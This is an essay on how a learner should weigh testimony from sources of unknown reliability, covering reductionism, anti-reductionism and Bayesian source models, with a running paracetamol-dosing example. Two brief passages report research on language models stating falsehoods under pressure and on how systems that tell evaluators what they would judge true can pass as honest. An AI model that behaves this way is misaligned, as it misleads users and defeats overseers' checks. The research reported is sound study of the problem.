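# How a learner should weigh testimony from sources of unknown reliability

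## What does it mean to weigh testimony?

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean what people rely on when they take someone's word for something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts every case in which one person tells another something, in or out of court. Most of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes from testimony. Weighing testimony means deciding how much a report should change one's beliefs, which is hardest when the hearer has no idea how reliable the source is.

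A parent whose ten-kilogram child has a fever wants to know the most paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) a child may have in a day, and opens three pages on unfamiliar sites. The first page has a maximum of 60 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 600 mg for this child. The second has a maximum of 90 mg per kilogram, or 900 mg. The third has no maximum, only a warning that repeated doses of about 90 mg per kilogram a day can injure a child's liver.

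The pages are imaginary, but their disagreement is based on real recommendations. *Comparison of Acetaminophen (Paracetamol) With Ibuprofen for Treatment of Fever or Pain* (Tan, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2020) gives the recommended daily maximum after the newborn period as 60 mg per kilogram in New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and 90 mg per kilogram in the United States. The liver warning comes from the *Nelson Textbook of Pediatrics*, as cited in *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children* (Alqahtani, Shati and colleagues, 2026).

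Asking a professional does not always help, because professionals can disagree. In *Childhood fever in well-child clinics*, a focus-group study, a nurse described parents coming back from the chemist or the family doctor to complain that the clinic had told them the wrong paracetamol dose, when the clinic had followed its own guidelines. Professionals' reference works differ too. *Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity and Dose Adjustment Recommendations* compared four of them on dose changes for patients with poor kidney function. For neostigmine, Medscape had no advice, another reference had only an instruction to adjust the dose, UpToDate had a precise adjustment, and according to DRUGDEX no adjustment was necessary.

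### Testimony, reliability and trust

An anonymous web page may not count as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out an influential definition that the philosopher C. A. J. Coady proposed in 1992. Under this definition, a statement is testimony only if it is evidence for its content and the speaker offers it as such, if the speaker has the competence or credentials to state the matter truly, and if it bears on an open question for people who need evidence. The competence requirement is awkward here because the parent is trying to judge whether a page's author is competent, and would need to know that already to tell whether the page was testimony.

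Other philosophers have loosened the definition. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who is wildly wrong about how often people spontaneously combust still seems to testify when they tell you about it. Jennifer Lackey separates what a speaker does from what a hearer does. On the hearer's side, there is testimony whenever the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying information. That fits web pages well enough. So testimony is a statement that someone takes as a reason to believe its content, and its source is the person, document or system it comes from.

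Reliability is how closely a source's reports track the truth on a given kind of question. Trust is the learner's own estimate of that reliability, and it can easily differ from the actual reliability. The learner can reason only from this estimate, although the source's actual reliability determines how often they end up with the truth. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one motorway and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is in fact reliable and Umar is not, but you have no reason to prefer either, so you should trust them equally, at least until you learn more.

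### Competence and honesty

A speaker can mislead you by being wrong or by lying. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, separates these two failures in a definition of trustworthiness. A speaker is trustworthy with respect to a particular utterance if the utterance is sincere and the speaker is competent on the matter. "Competent" here means that if the speaker were sincerely to assert the claim on that occasion, the claim would be true.

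The "if … were" wording matters because Fricker wants trustworthiness to depend on what the speaker is like. A simpler condition, "either the speaker does not assert this, or it is true", would also get a hearer from the assertion to the truth of the claim. But anyone who already knows the claim is true knows that this condition holds, without knowing anything about the speaker. A hearer could then credit a source with trustworthiness just because it happened to agree with what the hearer already knew.

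Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) make the same division in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, calling the two parts expertise and trustworthiness. In their example, a carpenter who knows wood may still lie about whether a certain wood suits your job if she has surplus stock to sell. *Clinical decision support tools*, a comparison of seven drug databases, includes a case that looks more like the opposite failure. RxList.com gave the dose of potassium iodide for a six-year-old in a radiation emergency as 100 mg instead of the correct 65 mg, presumably by mistake.

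Dishonesty and incompetence can both lead to a wrong dose, but it helps to separate them, mostly because different evidence bears on each. A motive to sell counts only against honesty, and a missing qualification only against competence. Fricker thinks hearers can often detect insincerity from a speaker's manner, but not honest error, so they usually need to know something about the speaker already to judge competence. The parent reading a web page has no tone of voice by which to judge sincerity, and little information about the writer's competence. Clarity matters too, since a speaker may be honest and well informed but still, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, express themselves ambiguously. A dose given without specifying whether it is per day or per administration could do as much harm as a false one.

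The distinction also holds for AI systems. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put language models in situations that gave them a reason to state something false, then asked them about the same matter neutrally to establish what each model "believed". They counted an answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the neutral one. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models are old now, and the figures are little guide to current ones, but they do show that a source can become much more knowledgeable without becoming more honest.

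A good record doesn't prove that a source is honest either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest AI system as one that accurately reports its beliefs. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce one, even if all the feedback is correct. This is because a system that gives whatever answers its evaluators would judge true can get the same feedback as an honest system, and the two may differ only on questions the evaluators cannot check.

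### Reliable about what?

A source can be reliable on one subject and not on another, so we can't simply call it reliable or unreliable. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a carpenter can advise on timber but may be no help on neurosurgery. Your friends, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are probably very good authorities on what music they like, but some of them are less good on politics.

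The same thing happens within what looks like a single subject. *Off-label use information in electronic drug information resources* scored drug references on their information about unapproved uses of medicines. On doses, Lexi-Drugs came first with 82% consistency, while Facts and Comparisons Off-Label scored 50% (7 of 14). On scope, meaning which uses each reference covered, Facts and Comparisons Off-Label came first with 89%. These scores measure agreement with the majority of references, not accuracy, and 14 doses is a small sample. Still, the scope scores would have been a poor guide for a doctor choosing a reference to use for doses.

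A source can also be unreliable about one thing and reliable about another. Friedl and colleagues imagine a weather station whose jammed wind gauge always shows no wind. A sensible learner who hears of this stops believing the wind readings but has no reason to stop believing the thermometer.

How finely to divide subjects is a matter of judgment. "Medicine" is too broad for the parent's purposes, and "the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a ten-kilogram child" is so narrow that no source will have a record on it. Which question a source is answering also matters. The 60 mg page and the 90 mg page might both accurately report their own countries' guidance, but they cannot both be right about the largest safe dose.

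### Bayes' rule with a known source

Suppose for a moment that the parent does know how reliable a source is. Probability theory then says exactly how far to move. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In this form, which the University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes’ rule* sets out, the rule is a single multiplication:

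posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior is the probability the learner gives the claim before getting the report, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

As a yes-or-no question, the parent's problem is whether 900 mg a day is within the safe limit for this child. The parent has no idea, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A source that is right 70% of the time on such questions answers "yes". The source has a 70% chance of saying "yes" if the true answer is yes, and a 30% chance if the true answer is no, since it would then have to be wrong. The likelihood ratio is 70/30, or 7/3. Multiplying the prior odds by 7/3 gives posterior odds of 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%.

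The belief equals the source's reliability only because the prior was even. If the parent had started at 10%, the prior odds would be 1 to 9, the posterior odds 7 to 27, and the posterior about 21%. After the same report from the same source, this parent would still think that 900 mg is probably too much.

The calculation also assumes that the source is right 70% of the time both when the claim is true and when it is false. Suppose a site answers "yes" to every question, and "yes" happens to be correct for 70% of them. The site is right 70% of the time, but its answers are worthless. It is certain to answer "yes" whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer should not change anyone's belief. A learner therefore needs to know how often the source is right when the correct answer is yes and how often it is right when the correct answer is no, rather than only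 its overall accuracy.

Bayes' rule gives the parent only a probability, so they still have to consider how harmful each mistake would be. A 70% chance that 900 mg is safe is a poor reason to give 900 mg. According to Alqahtani and colleagues, too little paracetamol mostly means a persistent fever and another trip to hospital, while too much can damage the liver. A parent might reasonably stay under 600 mg without deciding which page was right.

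### When nobody knows the 70%

The parent in the original case doesn't know how reliable the sites are, so has no figure like 70% to use. If the page with the 90 mg limit comes from a source that is right 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 19, and a 50% belief in that limit should rise to 95%. If the source is right half the time, the ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 50%. If it is right only 20% of the time, the ratio is 1/4 and the belief should fall to 20%. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer in each case but doesn't help the parent choose between the cases.

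The obvious fix is to guess how reliable the site is. A learner might guess that half of all such sites are right 90% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time. That averages 70%, so a belief of 50% moves to 70%, just as before. I think most people do something like this without noticing.

But a guessed reliability of 70% should change more easily than a measured one. A startling report from an unknown site is some evidence that the site is unreliable, whereas one such report does little to change a long, well-checked record. Madsen and colleagues describe learners who use the same report to revise both their belief in the claim and their trust in the source, which the simple calculation doesn't allow.

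The parent also needs a basis for the guess. The parent could look for reviews of the site, but those are also testimony from strangers. Counting the pages that agree is no safer, because one may draw on another. Tan and colleagues note that New Zealand's formulary for children draws on the British one, so a British page with a 60 mg limit might not independently confirm a New Zealand page with the same limit. Some philosophers would reply that a hearer may believe a stranger without any such estimate if nothing gives cause for doubt, but three contradictory pages do.

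### How a language model meets testimony

The parent might instead ask a language model, which then has to deal with the three pages. Friedl and colleagues write that an AI system receives information either in context or through pretraining and fine-tuning, so the model can encounter the pages when the parent asks or earlier, during training.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents. Each document slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training on the 60 mg page makes "60" a little more probable after a question about the maximum dose, and training on the 90 mg page does the same for "90". The two pages may be millions of documents apart, and the model has no record of which page caused which change. Fine-tuning changes the parameters in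 the same way, using a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as examples of good answers to medical questions. In both stages, developers do part of the weighing themselves by choosing which documents to include and how often.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input with the question, leaving the parameters unchanged. The input now contains all three pages, perhaps with their addresses and dates, so the contradiction is visible and the model can mention it to the parent. A bad page fetched this way can spoil one answer, whereas a bad page in the training data can affect every later answer on the subject, even when the software fetches no documents.

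## Does a stranger's word justify belief by itself?

Suppose the parent had opened only the first paracetamol page, and so had seen nothing to contradict its limit of 60 mg per kilogram. The parent knows nothing about who wrote the page. Philosophers disagree about whether the parent is justified in believing that limit.

They agree that people learn a great deal from others. Most of the debate is about how and when, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018). They also agree that a hearer should not believe a speaker if the hearer has a defeater, which is a reason to think that the report is false or its source unreliable. A defeater can itself be defeated. If a neighbour warns you that a plumber is a crook, and you then learn that the neighbour had mixed up two plumbers, the warning is no longer a reason to distrust the plumber. They disagree about whether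 the absence of defeaters is enough to justify believing the speaker.

Reductionists think a stranger's word does not justify belief by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if two conditions are met. First, the hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Second, the hearer must have no undefeated defeaters, meaning unanswered reasons for doubt. If this is right, testimony reduces to more familiar sources of belief. You hear the statement, remember how such statements have turned out before, and infer that this one is probably true.

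Anti-reductionists drop the first condition. They hold that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says as long as the hearer has no unanswered reason to doubt it. Fricker, who rejects this view, points out that it would let a hearer fully justify a belief just by saying "Someone told me so".

### Hume and the record of testimony

Reductionism goes back at least to David Hume. In his 1748 chapter *Of Miracles*, he argued that only experience can show us a connection between a report and a fact. In his view, we trust witnesses because we have found that the facts usually match their reports. We have also found that people have fairly good memories, lean towards the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Without those discoveries, Hume thought, we would have no confidence in testimony at all.

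Global reductionism requires a hearer to have reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable before believing anyone. In the Stanford encyclopedia's example, a friend tells you that he has a puppy. You reason that most people tend to say true things, so he probably has one.

C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could get the evidence for that second step without going in a circle. To check what Alice told you, you ask Bill, and to check Bill, you ask Carly. Eventually you either come back to Alice or need yet another person to ask. Coady thought Hume had made this mistake, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he documented several passages in which Hume's evidence for the reliability of testimony came from other people. A hearer who used only their own observations would avoid the circle but have too little evidence, because hardly anyone has personally checked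 more than a small part of the history, medicine or biology they believe.

James Van Cleve replies that he has checked thousands of reports with his own eyes, from the existence of the Taj Mahal to beer in the fridge and a restroom down the hall. He argues that the proportion of his checks that confirmed the report matters, not the proportion of his beliefs that he has checked. He is right that a sample can be enough, since a pollster doesn't need to ask everybody. But a sample has to resemble the population, and people mostly check what is easy to check. Jennifer Lackey observes that those who testify about Greece 2,500 years ago are very different from those who testify about objects in the next room. Even a perfect record of confirmed reports about beer in fridges therefore gives a learner little reason to trust a stranger about the largest safe dose of paracetamol.

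Tomoji Shogenji may have a better answer. People constantly rely on testimony to form expectations, so whenever events turn out as expected, the hypothesis that testimony is reliable gets a little support, even if nobody set out to test it. If a timetable and a street map get you to a meeting on time, you have tested several strangers' reports without noticing. This argument covers more cases than the fridge example, but still not the parent's, because a parent who always stays under the recommended maximum dose never finds out whether the maximum was correct.

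Hume's own view was less crude than the global version and came close to judging reports case by case. He thought that the strength of testimony depends on how regularly a particular kind of report has accompanied a particular kind of fact. He also listed grounds for suspicion, including witnesses who contradict each other, have an interest in what they say, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently.

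### One speaker at a time

Local reductionism requires reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. You can believe your friend when he says he has a new puppy because you have known him for years and have seen the new pets he told you about before.

Fricker defends a position of this kind. She concedes that the prospects for a global reduction seem hopeless, because infants acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting people. She thinks this doesn't matter, since someone who wants to justify one belief needs evidence about one speaker. Her target is an argument for the presumptive right that goes as follows:

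1. People often gain knowledge through testimony.
2. Hearers cannot generally get independent confirmation that a speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge through testimony only if hearers have a right to trust speakers without such confirmation.
4. So hearers have that right.

Fricker denies the second step. Her Local Reductionist Claim is that a hearer can sometimes have, or get, enough independent evidence to judge that a speaker is trustworthy about a particular utterance.

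"There can be occasions" is a modest claim. It refutes the argument, but it doesn't show that hearers have such evidence in most cases where we would ordinarily credit them with knowledge. In the best-known counterexample, you arrive in a new country and ask a person on the street for directions, and they tell you that your hotel is three blocks down the road. You seem justified in believing this, yet you know next to nothing about the person or how honestly people there answer such questions.

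Tim Kenyon replies that context can give hearers reasons to trust a speaker they don't know. A visitor asking for directions might notice that the stranger has just come out of a house nearby, has nothing obvious to gain from misdirecting anyone, and could easily have said "I don't know". This seems right about directions, but the more of these generic reasons a local reductionist accepts, the less the requirement rules out. If they are enough, nearly every stranger in the street will meet the requirement.

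Small children are a harder case. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to check a parent's record, so local reductionism, like global reductionism, seems to imply that the child isn't justified in believing what the parent says. Van Cleve accepts this, and says that young children's trust has only a practical justification. His position is consistent, but it is hard to believe in Alvin Plantinga's example of a five-year-old whose father tells him that Australia is a large country that has a continent to itself.

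Lackey instead argues that anti-reductionists face the same problem. A child who is too young to appreciate reasons for trust is presumably also too young to appreciate reasons for doubt, so the child should be unable to meet the no-defeater condition either. Anti-reductionists can answer that a child meets that condition simply by having no defeaters. Lackey would disagree, because she thinks that a child who encounters enough contrary evidence loses the right to a belief. Sanford Goldberg suggests that adults make up for what the child can't do by shielding the child from bad testimony. On his account, the child can know things, but this depends partly on the adults and not just on the child's own mind.

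Research on lie detection also poses a problem for local reductionism. Fricker wants hearers to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness, but Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from this research that monitoring produces true beliefs no more reliably than blind trust does. The evidence is disputed, and the Stanford encyclopedia cites Dan Sperber, and Paul Harris and colleagues, on the other side. Even if Michaelian is right, a hearer who is bad at spotting lies can still use other evidence, such as knowing that a salesman works on commission or that a friend's last ten tips were good. Blind trust would also still work well only where most people are honest and know what they are talking about.

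### Reid and the right to believe

Thomas Reid took the opposite view to Hume's in 1764. In *The Philosophy of Reid*, he describes two matching instincts. Speakers tend to tell the truth unless something tempts them not to (the principle of veracity), and hearers tend to believe them (the principle of credulity). If trust came from experience, he argues, it would grow with experience, so small children would believe nobody and the most worldly adults would be the most credulous. In fact, children believe everything until they encounter deceit.

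This is good evidence about how people come to believe testimony, but it doesn't show that they are right to. People are also born liking sugar, which is a poor guide to diet. Reid thought that God had implanted both instincts, which would explain why they fit together, but an argument that depends on this won't persuade everyone. He was also less trusting than his reputation suggests. He wrote that as people's reason matures, they learn to suspect some testimony and find grounds for relying on other testimony. The character of witnesses, their number and their lack of a personal stake can give their word far more authority than it has by nature. In practice, a sensible adult who followed Reid would probably believe most of the same people as one who followed Hume.

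Later anti-reductionists looked for a justification that didn't depend on instinct. Coady argued that if we met a group of Martians, we could work out what their words meant only by assuming that what they said generally matched what was going on around them. He concluded that any testimony we can interpret must be generally reliable. Peter Graham replied by imagining honest people who understand each other perfectly but have such poor memories or senses that most of their beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings are false. Coady's argument may well show that remarks like "here is a rock" are generally reliable, but it gives much less support to reports about distant or technical matters, for which people need testimony most.

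Tyler Burge's version of the presumptive right, the Acceptance Principle, is that a person may accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reasons against it (Graham 2016, *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*). Burge argued that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that reason is a guide to truth, so the statement gives a hearer some right to believe it even without evidence about the speaker. One objection, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a speaker's reason may be working badly, and that the argument would apply just as well in a world where most speakers were wrong. Lying also takes reason, so a rational speaker may still be lying.

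In *What's Wrong With Testimony?*, Graham keeps the principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. He bases the right to believe testimony on the contingent fact that human assertions are reliable enough in normal conditions. He suggests some causes of this reliability: parents want their children to know the truth, collaborators need each other's information, people want a reputation for honesty, and others pressure them to be honest. A hearer can have this right without knowing any of this. Even if testimony is less reliable than eyesight, as some critics say, it can still be reliable enough.

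This seems the most defensible form of anti-reductionism, but it applies better to the stranger in the street than to the web page. Graham's causes mostly affect speakers whom others can identify, or who care about the person they are talking to. Whoever wrote an anonymous page on paracetamol may have no reputation to lose and will never meet the child.

### Is this a charter for gullibility?

Fricker thinks a stranger's word does not justify belief by itself. Anti-reductionists say we have a presumptive right to believe what we are told unless we have reason to doubt it, which she calls "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". In one of her cases, someone reads a statement by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, with no reason to doubt or trust it. If anti-reductionism is true, the reader may believe the statement, which looks plainly irresponsible to reductionists.

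Most adults know that anybody can post anything online, and an anti-reductionist can count that knowledge as a defeater. Lackey's best-known case removes such background knowledge. Suppose you are walking home and some passing aliens drop a notebook in front of you. In it you find what seems to be an English account of hungry tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. You have no idea whether these aliens lie or joke, or even whether their words mean what they would in English. Lackey argues that you have no defeater but also no positive reason to believe the notebook, and that believing it would be irrational.

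Some anti-reductionists don't share Lackey's intuition. Christopher Green offers a parallel from perception. Suppose you suddenly find yourself somewhere unfamiliar and see objects through what looks like a window, though for all you know it is a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If you may believe your eyes without first ruling out the screen, Green asks, why may you not believe the notebook? A weaker reply is that the reader does have a defeater: tigers live on Earth, so a report in English of tigers among aliens ought to make a reader suspect a hoax. Lackey could avoid this objection by replacing the tigers with a creature nobody has heard of.

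Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson answer the charge differently. They argue that an anti-reductionist can require hearers to stay alert to signs of untrustworthiness, so that someone who would have missed those signs has no right to believe. Fricker has replied, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the remaining dispute may be over whether such a view still counts as "anti-reductionism". The requirement deals with ordinary gullibility fairly well, but it doesn't help with the notebook, where even the most alert reader would have nothing to notice.

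Anti-reductionism may also be an unstable compromise. Laurence BonJour argued that if evidence against your clairvoyant power would destroy your justification for relying on it, then having no evidence for the power should destroy that justification too. A reductionist can say the same about a speaker's reliability. Green answers by citing the law of fraud, under which victims lose their claim if they had reason to doubt the story, but not merely because they had no reason to think the fraudster reliable. The law makes the distinction anti-reductionists want, although courts have other reasons to favour victims over fraudsters.

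### Hybrid views

Some philosophers think that each side is right about different cases. In 1995, Fricker held that adults need positive reasons to believe a speaker, while children may believe whatever they have no reason to doubt. On this view, a child can learn from a parent, but an adult shouldn't believe a blogger without positive reasons. But adults learned much of what they use to judge speakers by trusting people as children. An adult who knows that doctors train for years probably heard it from somebody. If reasons like that count, the adult's justification still rests partly on testimony, and if they don't, few adults have enough other reasons to believe what they are told.

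Lackey sets one condition for the hearer and another for the speaker. The hearer needs some reasons that don't rest on testimony, but only enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. Lackey thinks even young children can have reasons this weak. The speaker must also be reliable. The visitor asking for directions can meet the first condition with ordinary observations, and a local who knows the streets meets the second. The notebook doesn't justify belief because its reader has no such reasons at all.

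Lackey's account handles the cases better than either of the simpler views, but it has a gap as advice to a learner, because the hearer often can't check its second condition. Two visitors could have the same reasons, ask two equally plausible strangers, and differ in justification because one of the strangers happens to be unreliable. Lackey could reply that she is saying what justification is, not telling visitors whom to ask, but a visitor choosing whom to believe still has only their own reasons to go on.

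### From a right to a probability

Suppose the visitor reaches a fork and asks a stranger whether the hotel is to the left or the right. The visitor has no idea, so the odds are even before the stranger says "left". If the visitor expects strangers to be right 80% of the time on such questions, whichever way the hotel lies, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, and the visitor should become 80% sure that the hotel is to the left. This starting trust looks a lot like an anti-reductionist's presumptive right, because the stranger's word counts for something before the visitor knows anything about the stranger.

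Defeaters fit this account too. Graham distinguishes undermining defeaters, which are reasons to distrust the source, from rebutting ones, which are reasons to think the claim false. If the visitor notices that the stranger is holding a map upside down, the visitor's trust might drop to 55%, and the visitor should then be only 55% sure of "left". If a signpost had already made the visitor 90% sure that the hotel was to the right, the prior odds on "left" would be 1 to 9. The stranger's word would multiply those odds by 4, giving 4 to 9, or about 31%.

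A reductionist will ask what justifies the 80%. Hume would have wanted a count of past cases. In his example, a hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other (about 67%) leave us doubtful, while a hundred with a single exception (about 99%) make us fairly confident. A visitor who has never kept such a count, even informally, seems unjustified in starting at 80%.

But it is not obvious where else to start. If the learner assumes strangers are right 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and nothing the stranger says about the fork makes any difference. Reid described this hearer, whose mind leans neither way and who gives a man's testimony no more authority than his dreams. Starting at 50% treats strangers as no better than coin tosses, which is also a claim about strangers and needs as much evidence as the 80% does. A reductionist can refuse to choose any number and suspend judgment,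 but then cannot apply Bayes' rule, which requires a probability.

Probability theory doesn't settle who is right, because it covers how learners should change their initial degrees of belief but mostly not what those should be. Two visitors could both start out 80% confident in a stranger's directions, one because of long experience of asking strangers the way and the other because of a tendency to trust friendly faces. Even if they responded identically to everything they heard afterwards, a reductionist would say that only the first was justified.

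Justification differs from degree of belief in other ways too. A starting trust of 55% is above chance, but nobody would say that a visitor who is 55% sure may believe that the hotel is to the left. Graham has defended a weaker principle, that testimony always supplies some justification, though not always enough for a justified belief. This principle matches a likelihood ratio above 1 quite well. The stronger thesis, that hearers may believe outright whatever they have no reason to doubt, doesn't correspond to any particular number.

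Even a very high probability may not be enough to justify a belief. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery can be 99.9999% sure that it will lose, yet many philosophers deny that they know this before the draw, and some deny that they may even believe it outright. Most people readily believe a football score they read in a newspaper, although newspapers surely get scores wrong more often than once in a million.

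Having the right to believe a source also doesn't mean the source is reliable. On Burge's account, as Graham explains it, hearers keep the right even when they are unknowingly in abnormal conditions, as long as their own faculties are working normally and they have no reason for suspicion. In a town where everyone enjoys misdirecting tourists, a visitor could have the right to believe directions that are wrong 80% of the time. The parent could be in the same position with a single plausible page about paracetamol, and would still want to know how likely the page was to be wrong before measuring out the medicine.

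## How far should one report from an unknown source move a belief?

A single report is evidence about both the claim and its source. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) imagine a reader, Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance claim online that childhood vaccines cause autism. Anna thinks this is false, so she has a reason to trust the acquaintance less. But she also has a reason to be slightly less sure that it is false, especially if she used to think the acquaintance was well informed. The parent with one page about paracetamol is in a similar position, and probability theory can be used to calculate how far trust in the source and belief in the claim should each move.

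### A perfect source or a random one

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) simplifies the problem by allowing only two kinds of source. A reliable source makes a claim whenever it is true and never when it is false. A randomiser makes the claim with the same probability whether or not it is true. The learner doesn't know which kind the source is.

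Call the learner's prior belief in the claim h, their trust that the source is reliable r, and the probability that a randomiser would make this particular claim a. If the claim is true, the report could come from a reliable source, which is certain to make it, or from a randomiser, which makes it with probability a. The probability of the report is then r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only a randomiser could have made it, so the probability is (1 − r)a. Bayes' rule gives:

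new belief = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

The new trust comes from the same reasoning. The probability that the source is reliable and makes the claim is hr, because a reliable source makes it only if it is true. The probability that the source is a randomiser and makes the claim is (1 − r)a. So:

new trust = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

If the source is reliable, the claim is certainly true, and if the source is a randomiser, the report carries no information and the learner should go back to h. The new belief therefore equals the new trust plus (1 − new trust) × h.

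All this assumes that the source's reliability is unrelated to whether the claim is true. That is usually a safe assumption, but Merdes and colleagues give an exception. If someone correctly tells you that people suffer from confirmation bias, then human sources, including that person, are less likely to be reliable.

No real website is always right or completely random. Merdes and colleagues defend the model as the least a learner can assume about a source when they don't know how it might go wrong. A trust of 0.5 can then represent a source that is right more often than chance, but not always.

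### Three reports from a stranger

Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be reliable or a randomiser, so r is 0.5. You have no idea whether your hotel is to the left or the right, so you ask, and the stranger says "left". A randomiser would say this half the time, so the report has a probability of 0.75 if the hotel is to the left and 0.25 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and your belief that the hotel is to the left rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Your trust in the stranger stays at 0.5, because a reliable stranger and a randomiser were equally likely to say "left".

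Now suppose you ask the stranger whether ticket 37 won a raffle with 100 tickets, and the stranger says "yes". A randomiser would again say this half the time, so the likelihood ratio is still 3. But your prior was only 0.01, so your belief rises to about 0.03. Your trust in the stranger falls to about 0.02, because a reliable stranger would almost certainly have said "no".

If you instead ask which ticket won, and the stranger says "37", a randomiser had only a 1% chance of picking that number. The probability of this report is 0.505 if ticket 37 won and 0.005 if it lost, so the likelihood ratio is 101. Your belief that ticket 37 won rises from 0.01 to about 0.505.

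| Question | h | a | Likelihood ratio | New belief | New trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the hotel left or right? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Did ticket 37 win? | 0.01 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Which ticket won? | 0.01 | 0.01 | 101 | 0.505 | 0.5 |

In both raffle cases, the same stranger tells you that the same ticket won, but one report leaves you almost sure that it lost and the other leaves you undecided. The only difference is how likely a randomiser was to make the claim. Trust also depends on this likelihood, rising if h is greater than a, falling if h is less than a, and staying the same if they are equal.

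The results also depend heavily on r, the starting trust, which the model doesn't supply. In the hotel case, a starting trust of 0.1 would take your belief to only 0.55, while 0.9 would take it to 0.95.

### Miracles and lottery tickets

The two raffle questions help explain an old dispute about miracles. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. Millican (2017), in *Hume's Maxim against Miracles*, derives this rule from two probabilities. Let m be the prior probability of the miracle, and f the probability that the witness is wrong, whether or not the miracle occurred. The probability of a true report of the miracle is m(1 − f), and that of a false one is f(1 − m). The true report is more probable only if m is greater than f.

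Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, gives the example of a yes-or-no test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. If the test is wrong once in a thousand times, about a thousand healthy people will test positive for every person who has the condition, so someone who tests positive almost certainly doesn't have it.

An old reply to Hume is that his rule would also stop us from believing newspapers. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper that names the wrong winner once in 10,000 draws reports that Smith won. A mistake by the newspaper is a hundred times more probable than a win for Smith, so under Hume's rule we shouldn't believe the report. The same would be true of any other winner, so the rule implies that nobody could learn from this newspaper who had won, which is plainly wrong.

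The rule fails here because a newspaper that gets the winner wrong could name any of 999,999 wrong tickets. If it is equally likely to name each of them, the probability that it will wrongly name Smith is about one in ten billion. The probability that Smith will win and the newspaper will correctly report it is about one in a million, so the report is about 10,000 times more likely to be true than false. Hume's rule compares the probability of the event with the probability of any error, but it should use the probability of this particular error. In a yes-or-no test, these two error probabilities are the same because there is only one way to be wrong.

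A report can be more credible when the source could have given several wrong answers, even if there are only a few. Millican imagines a daily draw with four outcomes, some much rarer than others, and a newspaper that is equally likely to report any of the three wrong outcomes when it makes a mistake. Suppose the newspaper is wrong 3% of the time and reports an outcome that occurs on 1% of days. If this were a yes-or-no test with a 3% error rate, you should be about 25% sure that the report was true. But when a different outcome occurs, only a third of the newspaper's errors name this one, so you should be about 49% sure.

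Richard Price, who attacked Hume's argument in 1767, went wrong in the opposite direction. He argued that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, any event they report becomes 90% likely, however improbable it was before. This is nearly right for lotteries, because when h and a are equal and small, trust stays the same and the new belief almost equals it. But it is badly wrong about the genetic test. Millican points out that Hume and Price both assumed that a given kind of testimony has its own probability of being true, whatever it reports.

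Whether a miracle report is more like a lottery result or a positive test for a rare condition depends on how often unreliable witnesses would report that particular miracle. Suppose you have a friend whom you trust at 0.99. If the friend reads out the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, you should be about 99% sure of it, since an unreliable friend would have no reason to choose that number. If the friend says "I've won the lottery", and an unreliable friend would say this one time in ten, you should be only about 0.1% sure. These numbers imply a one in a thousand chance that your friend would make up such a story. If 0.1% seems too low, you probably think that chance is much smaller.

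Hume thought that people love hearing and telling stories of wonders, which would make false reports of miracles fairly common. That is a good reason for suspicion, but someone who believes in a particular miracle can argue that its witnesses were unlike most storytellers. Hume's defenders also can't rely much on people like Henry, who tells one incredible story after another until nobody believes him. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* argues that Henry's case is special because each story supports only the event it describes, while all of them support the hypothesis that he is a liar. We don't have that combined evidence against a witness who reports only one improbable event.

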